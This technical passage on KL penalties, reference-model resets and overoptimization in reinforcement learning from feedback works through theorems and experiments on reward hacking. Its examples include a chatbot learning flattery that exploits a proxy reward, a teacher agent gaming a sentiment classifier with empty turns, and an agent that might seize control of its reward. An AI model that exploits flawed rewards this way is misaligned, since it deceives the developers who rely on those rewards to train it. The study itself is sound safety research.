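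The cap also weakens if the agent quantilizes each step separately. With q = 0.1, six steps can multiply the probability of a harmful sequence by a million. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this compounding, but it doesn't help if the reference model is already likely to do harm.

If rewards are bounded, a KL penalty caps how much more likely the best policy can make a response than the reference model does. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the cap is a factor of exp(1/β). This is about 22,000 at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.01 it is about 10^43, which is too high to limit the policy in practice.

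### When the proxy reward is wrong

Designers usually justify the penalty by saying that the proxy is accurate near the reference model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) states that this argument assumes a known limit on the proxy's error at each distance from the reference. Such a limit always exists if the rewards are bounded, but it may be too loose to help, and estimating a useful one for a real reward model is a separate problem.

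Overoptimization can happen even when the reference model stays fixed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) cite experiments by Leo Gao and others in which the true reward started to fall once the KL divergence grew too large, and ask whether a small enough divergence always prevents this.

Whether a KL penalty protects the true reward depends on how often the proxy makes enormous errors. Let the proxy reward be the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that, under the reference model, the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1. A policy that raises the probability of an error above one million from 10^−12 to 10^−5 adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that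 with heavy-tailed errors, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, while their true reward is no better than the reference model's.

If the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent, the result reverses. The best policy's true reward then grows without limit as β falls, provided the true reward has no upper limit.

To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The rewards from one, Starling 7B-alpha, looked roughly normal and therefore light-tailed on 16,000 sequences generated by a Llama chat model. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored too highly. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would raise its average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference model.

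This is reassuring about extreme errors in those models, but not ordinary ones. Kwa and colleagues note that real errors probably aren't independent of quality, so their positive theorem may not apply. They also warn that if the error is heavy-tailed, a controller that adjusts β to hold the divergence at a target will probably leave the true reward close to the reference model's.

*Correlated Proxies*, which defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, proves a guarantee that does not require independence. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure each gain over that policy in standard deviations. Then

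true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) )

where χ² = E[ π/π_ref − 1 ], averaged over the policy's behavior, is another measure of divergence. It grows in proportion to the probability ratio, while KL grows only with the ratio's logarithm. For the policy that gives a one-in-a-million response half the time, χ² is about 250,000. With a correlation of 0.9, the proxy gain would have to exceed 218 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement.

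The guarantee also requires measuring divergence over both the states an agent reaches and the actions it takes. In a simulation of patients with diabetes, the proxy counts the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. A penalty on differences in how often the two policies visit each state captures that drift.

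*Correlated Proxies* reports the following true rewards, where higher is better (those for traffic and glucose are in thousands):

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose monitoring | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
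| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Every penalty prevented the disastrous results in the "no penalty" column. For the chatbot, which gives a single response, states make no difference, and χ² was only slightly better than KL. That advantage could grow for agents that act over many steps. However, the table uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and designers normally can't observe true reward.

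### Staying close to an imitator

Designers often want a system to stay close to a trusted person's behavior, but what they have is a model that learned to predict what people do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that a system can stay close to this model without staying close to the person.

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so two small divergences can add up to a large one. Suppose a person never takes a certain action and an imitator takes it 0.1% of the time. KL(person ‖ imitator) is then only 0.001 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes does what the person never would. Imitation learning makes KL(person ‖ imitator) small, but this does not limit KL(policy ‖ person).

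Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the person acts. Before seeing any data, it gives each hypothesis a weight of 2^(−length), where the length is that of the program in bits. Let U be the agent's utility function, E an event that has never happened before, and v any value below the best achievable one. Once E happens, there is a policy that achieves more than v and whose divergence from the imitator, in bits, is less than

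d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ)

Here K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The bound applies to the rest of the agent's lifetime and does not depend on how safely the person behaves.

Cohen and colleagues prove this by giving every hypothesis a twin that behaves identically until E happens and then switches to a policy worth more than v. Because E has never happened, the data cannot distinguish a hypothesis from its twin. If the switch adds 30 bits to the program, the twins keep at least 2^-30 of the total weight, or about one billionth. The imitator must therefore give the high-reward policy at least that much probability after E. Adopting this policy adds at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats, to the agent's KL divergence from the imitator, however long the agent follows it.

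This matters if the utility function is flawed and near-perfect scores require something harmful, such as seizing control of the reward. More training data barely helps, because it only makes simple unprecedented events rarer. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

Their experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation with Mixtral, which played the student and was also the reference model. A sentiment classifier rewarded the agent for positive replies on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation instead of a fixed β.

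When allowed a KL divergence of 20 nats from the original model, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student said nothing in response, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 each time. Much of the allowed divergence was used on the first few silent turns, and continuing the pattern added little. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it did the same less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it judged the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

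A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers' conversations would look like the agent's, so they infer that the agent is further from real teachers than from Mixtral. They did not measure the distance to real teachers, and web text may contain many badly formatted transcripts with empty turns. The experiment shows that once a simple pattern has begun, continuing it adds little to the penalty. It does not test the theorem, because Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator and silence is simple for reasons other than being optimal.

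Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as the reference. It keeps only the hypotheses with enough weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three of these hypotheses give an action probabilities of 20%, 5% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The imitator's action probabilities then add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that it asks a person for help.

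If the true description of the person is among the remaining hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any policy within a KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the person, which restores the missing guarantee. The agent needs help less often over time. No one yet knows how to build a practical version, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend an ensemble of networks as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic.

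### Choosing the reference model

An imitator can also be too certain. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots whose reference policy was a neural network trained on expert demonstrations. The network predicts an average action and a variance, and away from the demonstrations the variance collapsed toward zero. This matters because the penalty contains the term

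(difference between average actions)² / (2 · variance)

The penalty includes the squared difference between the robot's average action and the reference model's, divided by twice the reference model's variance. For a difference of 1, shrinking the variance from 1 to 0.0001 raises this term from 0.5 to 5,000. The penalty then forces the robot to copy the reference model's guess in situations the expert never faced. Rudner and colleagues replaced the reference network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data, and the robots learned much better.

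For language models, a natural choice of reference is a model that has already had safety training. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty toward such a model prevents emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice, or on insecure code, with and without the penalty toward the original model. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions.

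| Training data | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 |
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 |

The penalty removed more than 90% of the misaligned answers in each case, but it also stopped the model from learning some harmless tasks. In one task, the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division swapped meanings. Ordinary training reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the swapped versions, while training with the penalty stayed at 0% or 1%. On questions in Faroese, accuracy was slightly higher with the penalty (44.6%) than without it (41.6%), although the original model had also scored zero on those. This may be because the original model was confident about ordinary arithmetic but unsure about Faroese. Most of these figures come from single runs.

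The protection may not last. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and others in which a little further training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread. They also found a good alternative to the penalty, which was to mix in a few safe examples chosen because misaligned models assign them especially low probability. This reduced misalignment by 94% on average and did not block the arithmetic task, though it left more incoherent answers than the KL penalty did.

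Designers can also limit the penalty to certain prompts. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) measures divergence from the safety-trained model only on a separate set of alignment prompts, so the penalty does not directly oppose changes on the new task.

Another option is to use several reference models. In *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Le, Tran and colleagues (2024) adapt DPO to a weighted sum of KL penalties. They optimize a lower bound on that objective, which amounts to using the weighted harmonic mean of the models' probabilities as a single reference. The same derivation as for one model shows that the exact optimum uses the weighted geometric mean. If two equally weighted models give a response probabilities of 10% and 0.1%, the geometric mean is 1% and the harmonic mean is 0.2%, before rescaling.

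Both averages are below the ordinary mean of about 5%, so one model that assigns a response low probability can do much to suppress it, somewhat as in the pessimistic imitator. But a good response also becomes less likely if only one model assigns it high probability. Le and colleagues had to limit how far the additional models' log-probabilities could differ from the starting model's, because large mismatches can make training unstable. With that limit, their method scored 1.2% higher than ordinary DPO on average across a set of general benchmarks.

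## What resetting the reference model does to the optimum

A KL penalty toward a fixed reference model limits how far the best policy can move, however long training runs, and resetting the reference model removes that limit. If training exactly solves the problem with penalty strength β k times, resetting the reference model to each solution, it reaches the same policy as solving it once with strength β/k and the original reference model. Resets can also make training much faster, because they keep good but uncommon responses from becoming too rare to learn from. Whether resets make a model safer depends on whether the reward is right.

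### Hard resets and gradual averaging

A hard reset copies the policy into the reference model at intervals:

1. Set the policy and the reference model to the initial model.
2. Train the policy for some number of steps on the reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model.
3. Replace the reference model with the current policy and return to step 2.

Each pass through step 2 is a stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports stages of 400 training steps, with β = 0.001, for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Each step used 512 responses, so each reference model was used for about 200,000 responses. Designers can also reset the reference model once the reward stops rising.

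Gradual averaging moves the reference model a little after every training step:

θ_ref ← α · θ + (1 − α) · θ_ref

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters and θ_ref for the reference model's. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) calls this a soft update and applies both kinds of update to DPO, KTO and a related method. The reference model is fixed at α = 0 and is always a copy of the latest policy at α = 1. If the policy stops moving, a reference model with α = 0.01 takes 69 steps to close half the gap to it.

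The policy can drift without limit even while its gap from the reference model stays small. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, work out how the gap develops when the reward pushes steadily in one direction. Suppose the reward pushes a parameter forward by 1 unit per step, and the penalty pulls it back by 4% of its gap from the reference model. If the reference model is fixed, the parameter stops 25 units from its starting value, where the push and the pull balance. If the reference model instead moves 1% of the way toward the policy at each step (α = 0.01), the gap settles at 20 units. The pull is then 0.8 units, so the parameter and the reference model both keep advancing by 0.2 units per step. After 10,000 steps the gap is still 20 units, but the policy is about 2,000 units from where it started.

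This calculation assumes that the push and the sensitivity of the KL divergence to the parameters barely change. It also fails if the pull in a single step exceeds (2 − α) times the gap, because the gap then swings back and forth and grows.

In a real run, the reward gradient shrinks as fewer changes to the policy can raise its reward. Only then can a moving reference model stop changing. If the policy and the reference model have both stopped changing, they are identical, so the penalty and its gradient are zero. The reward gradient must then also be zero, as it is at the end of training without a penalty.

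### Why k stages equal one weaker penalty

For hard resets, there is an exact formula. The first stage's optimum is the reweighted reference model from the previous section:

π_1(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

The sign ∝ means that the probabilities still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. After a reset, the second stage reweights π_1 in the same way:

π_2(y) ∝ π_1(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( 2 · r(y)/β )

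Every further stage multiplies by the same factor, so after k stages

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( k · r(y)/β )

Ackermann and colleagues show that training to the optimum in k stages, and resetting the reference model to the result after each one, gives the same optimum as a single stage with a fixed penalty of strength β/k against the original reference. If β differs between stages, the values of 1/β add up. For example, stages at β = 1/2 and β = 1/4 are equivalent to a single stage at β = 1/6.

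Suppose a chatbot can answer honestly or give a flattering answer that exploits a flaw in the proxy reward. The starting model flatters 1% of the time. Flattery earns a proxy reward of 1, honest answers earn 0, and β is 0.5. Each stage multiplies the odds of flattery by e², or about 7.4.

| Stages completed | Probability of flattery | KL from that stage's reference model | KL from the starting model |
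|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 35.5% | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 80.3% | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 96.8% | 0.12 | 4.32 |

With a fixed reference model, the best policy would flatter 6.9% of the time no matter how long training continued.

An engineer who logs only the divergence from the current reference model never sees more than 0.42 nats. The four logged values sum to 0.96 nats, less than a quarter of the divergence from the starting model, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality.

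When rewards lie between 0 and 1, each stage's optimum is at most 1/(8β²) nats from that stage's reference model, or 0.5 nats at β = 0.5. But β does not limit the total distance from the starting model. As stages accumulate, that distance approaches ln(1/p), where p is the probability that the starting model gives a highest-scoring response. This limit is 4.6 nats for flattery that starts at 1% and 20.7 nats for an exploit that starts at one in a billion. At β = 0.5, the exploit passes 50% in the eleventh stage.

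Running twice as many stages halves the effective penalty, so the number of resets controls the result as much as β does. That number often depends only on how long a run lasts. However, the tendencies and gaps that the best policy inherits from a fixed reference model remain after any number of resets.

In DPO, resets compound the effect of each preference in a similar way. With the earlier 60% preference for A over B and β = 0.1, minimizing the loss exactly raises A's probability relative to B's by a factor of about 58. After a reset, the loss measures change from this new ratio, so minimizing it exactly again on the same data brings the total factor to about 3,300, even though the judges' preference is no stronger.

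Gorbatovski and colleagues accept that resets relax the constraint to the starting model. They use resets because DPO's loss flattens as the policy moves away from its reference model, and a reset makes the loss steep again. They suspect that the flattening can leave training stuck after it has lowered the probabilities of both responses in a pair and shifted the lost probability to responses outside the data.

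### How coverage collapses under a fixed reference

The strongest theoretical case for resets concerns speed. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, ask which algorithms can quickly amplify good responses that the starting model already gives fairly often. They measure this ability by response coverage:

C(π) = E[ 1 / π(best responses | x) ]

A best response is one with the highest reward. The coverage C is the expected number of attempts the model takes to produce a best response, averaged over prompts, so lower is better. If a model gives a best response 50% of the time on one prompt and 1% on another, its coverage is (2 + 100)/2 = 51.

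Coverage also determines how well best-of-N sampling works, a much simpler method that draws N responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It misses the best responses with probability at most C/N, so when C is 6, 600 samples are enough for a 99% success rate. Coverage never changes because the method always samples from the starting model. In reinforcement learning, the samples come from the policy, whose coverage can get far worse even while its average reward rises, which Huang and colleagues call coverage collapse.

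They demonstrate it with a single prompt. Response 1 earns a reward of 1, response 2 earns slightly less, 1 − 3ε, and a large number of other responses earn 0. The starting model gives response 1 one sixth of the time and response 2 one third of the time, and the others share the remaining half. The policy has a separate adjustable score for each response, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of those scores. Without a penalty, each training step changes a response's score in proportion to

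π(y) · ( r(y) − average reward )

At ε = 0.01, the average reward starts at 0.49. The formula gives a starting rate of increase of 0.085 for response 1's score and 0.16 for response 2's. Response 2's score rises almost twice as fast because the policy gives that response more often. The 100 worthless responses are each rare, so their scores fall slowly and response 2 has time to build a large lead. Once response 2 dominates, the average reward is close to 0.97. Response 1 still has a higher reward, but it has become so rare that its score hardly changes.

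Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound for this example. To get within ε of the highest possible reward and stay there, training must first pass through a policy whose coverage is about exp(1/(4√ε)), up to a small constant factor. The number of training steps is at least proportional to this coverage. The bound holds even with exact gradients, whether training uses a fixed penalty of any strength or no penalty. It covers every ε up to 1/64 and every learning rate up to 1/5.

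A fixed penalty fails here because it has to be weak. In the example, getting within ε of the highest reward requires β to be at most about 2.2ε. At ε = 0.01, the usual reverse KL penalty is then only about 0.024, even for a policy that always gives response 2 and never response 1.

At moderate accuracy, the problem is less severe than the exponential implies. At ε = 0.001, the probability of response 1 falls from one in 6 to between one in 390 and one in 8,100, and a policy stuck on response 2 loses only 0.003 of reward. Coverage collapse reduces reward more when the best response is much better than the popular one, as in the simulation below.

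### Resets as mirror descent

Mirror descent is an older optimization method that takes a series of steps and penalizes each step for moving away from the point where it began. Applied to policies with a KL penalty, it is the same as training in stages with hard resets. Huang and colleagues call their version Approximate Policy Mirror Descent because real training only approximates the optimum of each stage.

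If every stage is exact, the expected reward J approaches its highest possible value J* at the rate

J* − J(π_k) ≤ β · ln C(π_ref) / k

The proof tracks p, the probability of giving a best response to one prompt, which starts at p_0. Each stage raises ln p by at least 1/β times the reward shortfall that remains after it. Since p can't exceed 1, these increases total at most ln(1/p_0), so the shortfalls sum to at most β · ln(1/p_0). The reward never falls from one stage to the next, so after k stages the latest shortfall is the smallest and is at most β · ln(1/p_0) / k. Averaging over prompts gives the formula.

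Because the bound on the number of stages is logarithmic, it is only three times as large for a starting model that produces a best response one time in a million as for one that does so one time in 100. The probability of a best response also never falls, which rules out coverage collapse.

Huang and colleagues simulated a version of their example with a larger gap. The best response had a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1/16, while the runner-up had a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 1/3. With a fixed reference model, the penalty had to be lowered to β = 0.042 to allow an average reward of 0.99, which training reached after 7,364 steps. With a reset every 100 steps, training could use β = 1.28, about 30 times as strong, and reached 0.99 after 2,911 steps, in its thirtieth stage. Since 1.28/30 is about 0.043, the two methods were approaching almost the same exact optimum,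 but resets made training faster.

The formula for exact stages needs few assumptions, but actual training has to find each optimum from samples. Huang and colleagues' guarantees for the full process assume that training adjusts the policy's weights on fixed features of the prompt and response, and that the reward is linear in the same features. Their analysis treats each response as a single action and does not cover tasks with several rounds of interaction. Under these assumptions, a simplified form of PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) with resets needs a number of steps proportional to C(π_ref)/ε³, up to logarithmic factors, rather than exponentially many.

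Similar guarantees cover methods that have no explicit KL penalty. The training of Kimi K1.5 and K2, two large language models, minimized a squared error of the form

( β · ln( π(y)/π_k(y) ) − ( r(y) − b ) )²

where π_k is the latest policy and b is its average reward. This fits the log ratio to (r(y) − b)/β, so each new policy is approximately a reweighted copy of the last one, and the reference model resets every time. Unlike a baseline in an ordinary policy gradient, this b affects the solution because it is inside a square. Using the average reward keeps the policy somewhat closer to π_k than the exact optimum would be.

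### What follows if the reward is wrong

Huang and colleagues' theorems apply to whatever reward is used in training. In the chatbot example, flattery has the highest proxy reward, so it is the best response by their definition, and the starting model's coverage is 100. Convergence then means that flattery's share of responses approaches 100%, and preserving coverage means that flattery never becomes less common than at the start. Coverage collapse might even keep the true reward from falling here, if training settles on a common honest answer before it finds a rare exploit, but nobody could rely on that.

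For a math problem with a checkable answer, the highest-scoring responses are usually correct, so converging on them faster mostly helps. But a reward model may be accurate only near the starting model, and resets remove the limit that kept the policy there. At β = 0.5, one exact stage can make a response at most 7.4 times as likely, while ten stages with resets raise that cap to about 485 million.

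Results about weak fixed penalties also apply to k exact stages, with β/k in place of β. If the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, Kwa and colleagues' theorem implies that more resets keep improving the true reward, provided the true reward has no upper limit. If the response with the highest proxy reward is an exploit, more resets make that exploit more common.

Resets also preserve the effects of past mistakes. Suppose developers discover the flattery after two stages and correct the reward, so that flattering and honest answers both earn 0. With a fixed reference model, the optimum would return to 1% flattery. With resets, the new reference model flatters 35.5% of the time, and the optimum stays there because the rewards are equal. To return to 1%, the developers would have to restore the original reference model or give flattery a reward of −1 for two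 more stages. Retraining the reward model at each reset can therefore stop an exploit from growing without undoing its earlier growth.

### When stages are only approximate

Real stages usually end before the policy reaches the optimum. If each stage of the chatbot's training reweights responses by only exp( r/(2β) ), four stages leave flattery at 35.5% instead of 96.8%. With very weak penalties, the exact formula is little help in predicting where training will end. At β = 0.001, the value in *DeepSeek-R1*, a stage that reached the optimum would multiply the odds of a response by e^1000 for each additional point of reward. A stage of 400 steps is unlikely to come anywhere near that.

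Resetting the reference model after every gradient step removes the KL penalty altogether. The gradient of the KL divergence is zero when the policy equals its reference model, so the first step after a reset is the same as a step without a penalty, whatever β is. Huang and colleagues' lower bound for unpenalized training therefore applies. They note that practical recipes often take only one to four gradient steps on each batch of responses, while their theory supports solving each stage more fully. Many of these recipes rely on clipping, which limits how much large changes in a response's probability count toward the objective. Whether clipping alone can prevent coverage collapse is an open question.

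Errors can also compound from stage to stage. If training accidentally makes a good response rare, a fixed reference model still gives it a high probability, so the penalty favors making it common again. After a reset, the response is rare in the reference model too, so the penalty no longer favors its recovery.

Huang and colleagues prove that small enough errors do no serious damage. For a run of k stages, they require each stage's policy to have a KL divergence from the exact optimum of at most

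1 / ( 64 · C(π_ref) · k² · ln(e · k) )

The final shortfall is then at most β · ln(2 · C(π_ref))/k, only slightly worse than with exact stages. On most prompts, the policy at every stage gives a best response at least half as often as the starting model does.

With a starting coverage of 100 and ten stages, the condition has a tolerance of about 0.0000005 nats, and "most prompts" means at least 72% of them. A few hundred noisy steps on a large language model are unlikely to be that precise. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and less precise stages can work well. In the simulation, resetting every 10 steps instead of every 100 cut the number of steps needed to reach a reward of 0.99 from 2,911 to 520.

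Resetting the reference model also stops being equivalent to weakening the penalty when each stage is only approximately optimized, because methods with the same exact optimum can stop at different policies before reaching it. Ackermann and colleagues tried a weaker fixed penalty and one that fell to β/i in stage i, and neither achieved as high a true reward as resets did.

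## Experiments with moving reference models

Moving the reference model during training has improved language models in several experiments, but not reliably. In the most careful comparison, resetting the reference model raised one summarization model's win rate from 62% to 78% but did not change another's. In image generation, researchers warn that a reference model that follows the policy too closely encourages reward hacking.

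### Moving the reference model in DPO

In 2024, Gorbatovski and colleagues tested hard resets and gradual averaging in DPO, KTO and Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which all learn from a fixed set of human preferences. IPO resembles DPO but pushes the log ratio between preferred and rejected responses toward a set target instead of always rewarding a larger ratio.

The researchers trained Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters on two datasets, one of conversations with an assistant and one of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared 500 responses from each model trained with a moving reference to those of a model trained with a fixed one. This gave six comparisons for each method and type of update. The table shows in how many of these GPT-4 preferred the responses of the model with the moving reference more often.

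| Method | Gradual averaging (α = 0.6) | Hard reset every 512 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| IPO | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| KTO | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

Many of the margins were small. With 500 responses, a gap of less than about 8 percentage points could easily be chance, and only seven of the 15 wins for hard resets had larger margins. The largest was for the 12-billion-parameter KTO model on summarization, where GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries 50.8% of the time and rejected them 34.2% of the time. Gradual averaging lost two of the IPO comparisons by 9 points.

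With an α of 0.6, the reference model is never more than about 1.7 steps behind the policy if the policy moves steadily. The DPO loss then measures only the last step or two of change, so its gradient never shrinks much on any pair in the data.

The gains were larger for some versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. These runs used a hard reset every 32 steps.

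| Starting model and method | Fixed reference | Hard resets |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, DPO | 18.2% | 27.7% |
| Base model, IPO | 14.4% | 28.1% |
| Base model, KTO | 14.2% | 16.5% |
| Instruction-tuned model, DPO | 40.3% | 42.8% |
| Instruction-tuned model, IPO | 35.6% | 42.6% |
| Instruction-tuned model, KTO | 33.1% | 41.3% |

Gorbatovski and colleagues copied the setup of an earlier paper and took their fixed-reference results from it, so small differences in training could account for part of the gap between fixed and moving references. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, hard resets did not improve the instruction-tuned DPO model, which scored 32.4% with them and 32.6% without.

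They also tested whether a moving reference reduces overoptimization. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model at several values of β, and GPT-4 graded its answers to 150 provocative prompts on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness. Models that stayed close to the starting model did about equally well with either kind of reference. Among models that moved further from it, those trained with a moving reference scored higher. The best scores also came from models trained with a moving reference. This suggests that distance from the starting model was not what lowered quality.

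### NVIDIA's prolonged training

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes ProRL, an attempt at NVIDIA to keep reinforcement learning productive for much longer than usual. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 136,000 problems in math, programming, science, logic and instruction following, using programs to score the answers. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours.

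One set of GRPO experiments used a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001) because responses quickly lost variety without one. But as training went on, the penalty came to dominate the loss and the policy improved more and more slowly. GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, so the reward part of the loss stays about the same size, while the penalty grows as the policy moves away from its reference.

The way engineers estimate the KL divergence may help explain how such a small β could matter. For each sample, Liu and colleagues used the estimate

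ρ − ln ρ − 1, where ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y)

If the policy is 10,000 times as likely as the reference model to give a response, the estimate is 8.2. If the policy is 10,000 times less likely to give the response but samples it anyway, the estimate is about 9,990. Multiplying this by 0.0001 gives a penalty of about 1, similar in size to a typical rescaled reward. Such samples are rare, but they could cause sudden spikes in the measured divergence. Liu and colleagues saw spikes but don't attribute them to such samples.

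They remedied this with a hard reset when validation scores fell or stopped improving. Each reset also cleared the optimizer's running averages of past gradients, which determine the size and direction of each update.

The whole process took eight runs. The first ended with unstable training and falling scores. The second continued with the same settings after a reset, and the scores rose again. Later runs also added new data, penalized responses that failed to end, sampled more responses per problem and allowed longer ones. The final model's average scores were higher than the starting model's by 14.7 points in math, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in instruction following and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets.

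These gains come from the whole recipe. The best evidence for resets is that extending the first run without a reset caused a sharp drop in programming scores. But Liu and colleagues did not test the new reference model separately from the cleared optimizer, so either could have restored stability. They also used scores on parts of the benchmarks they later reported to decide when to intervene.

### Summarization with a known true reward

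Ackermann and colleagues designed an experiment in which they could measure the true reward. The task was again to summarize Reddit posts, but an 8-billion-parameter reward model called Skywork took the place of human judges. Its scores counted as the true, or "gold", reward. The experiment had four steps:

1. Fine-tune a small language model on example summaries.
2. Sample 278,496 pairs of summaries from it and let the gold model choose the better one in each pair.
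3. Train a proxy reward model on those choices.
4. Train the policy on the proxy reward, then use the gold model to compare its summaries with the dataset's own.

The researchers tuned β separately for each method. For the smaller Pythia model, they tried values from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 when they reset the reference every 200 steps. The table gives the win rates against the dataset's summaries.

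| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| DPO, fixed reference | 45.9% | 68.0% | 48.5% | 71.6% |
| DPO, resets | 45.5% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 73.4% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets raised the win rates of three of the four GRPO models by 8 to 16 points, and the smaller Pythia model with resets beat the larger one without them. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did not improve. It already had the highest win rate with a fixed reference, so it may have had less overoptimization to correct.

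Resets barely affected DPO in this experiment, with differences of less than 2 points in either direction, so the large DPO gains on Llama 3 look less general. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets mainly stop a policy from exploiting a reward model, and DPO has no separate reward model.

### Why weakening the penalty was not enough

Five stages at β = 0.3, each trained to its exact optimum before the reference is reset, have the same final optimum as a single stage at β = 0.06. Ackermann and colleagues compared training with resets at β = 0.3 with training on a fixed reference at β = 0.06. After 1,200 steps, the two policies had similar proxy rewards, but the one trained with resets had a much higher gold reward. Policies at the same optimum would have had the same gold reward, so at least one run had not reached that optimum.

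Reducing the penalty coefficient to β/i in stage i came closer to matching resets than keeping β constant, but still fell short. This counts against the idea that resets help only by stopping the penalty from dominating the loss, since a smaller β would do that too. It doesn't rule the idea out for NVIDIA's training, which used a different kind of reward and a penalty thousands of times weaker.

Ackermann and colleagues' own explanation is that resets lead to flatter optima. An optimum is flat if small changes to the model's parameters hardly lower the proxy reward, and sharp if they lower it a lot. To measure sharpness, the researchers made 32 random changes to the parameters and recorded the largest drop in reward.

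Within each stage, the gradient was large at first and the proxy reward rose quickly. After the reward leveled off, the gradient shrank and the optimum became flatter. The proxy reward model also became more accurate on the policy's own summaries. The next stage therefore began in a region where the proxy was more reliable, and the new reference model kept the policy near that region.

Their theory connects flatness to accuracy. Small gradients favor parameters around which the reward is flat, and near those parameters the policy rarely produces two similar responses with very different proxy rewards. If the true reward changes gradually between similar responses, any such pair is a sign that the proxy is wrong.

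The last step has a formula. Call two responses similar if their true rewards can differ by at most d, and let P be the probability that two samples from the policy are similar but have proxy rewards more than K apart. For K above d, the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss (its average error in predicting preferences) exceeds that of the true reward by at least

2 · ( σ(K) − σ(d) )² · P

With d = 0.5, K = 3 and P = 10%, this is 0.022. For comparison, guessing every preference at random gives a loss of 0.693.

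The proof assumes a policy that outputs continuous actions with random noise, which is a poor description of a language model. It also doesn't cover a proxy with a broad, flat region of wrong answers, where a policy could hack its reward without any sign of it in the gradient.

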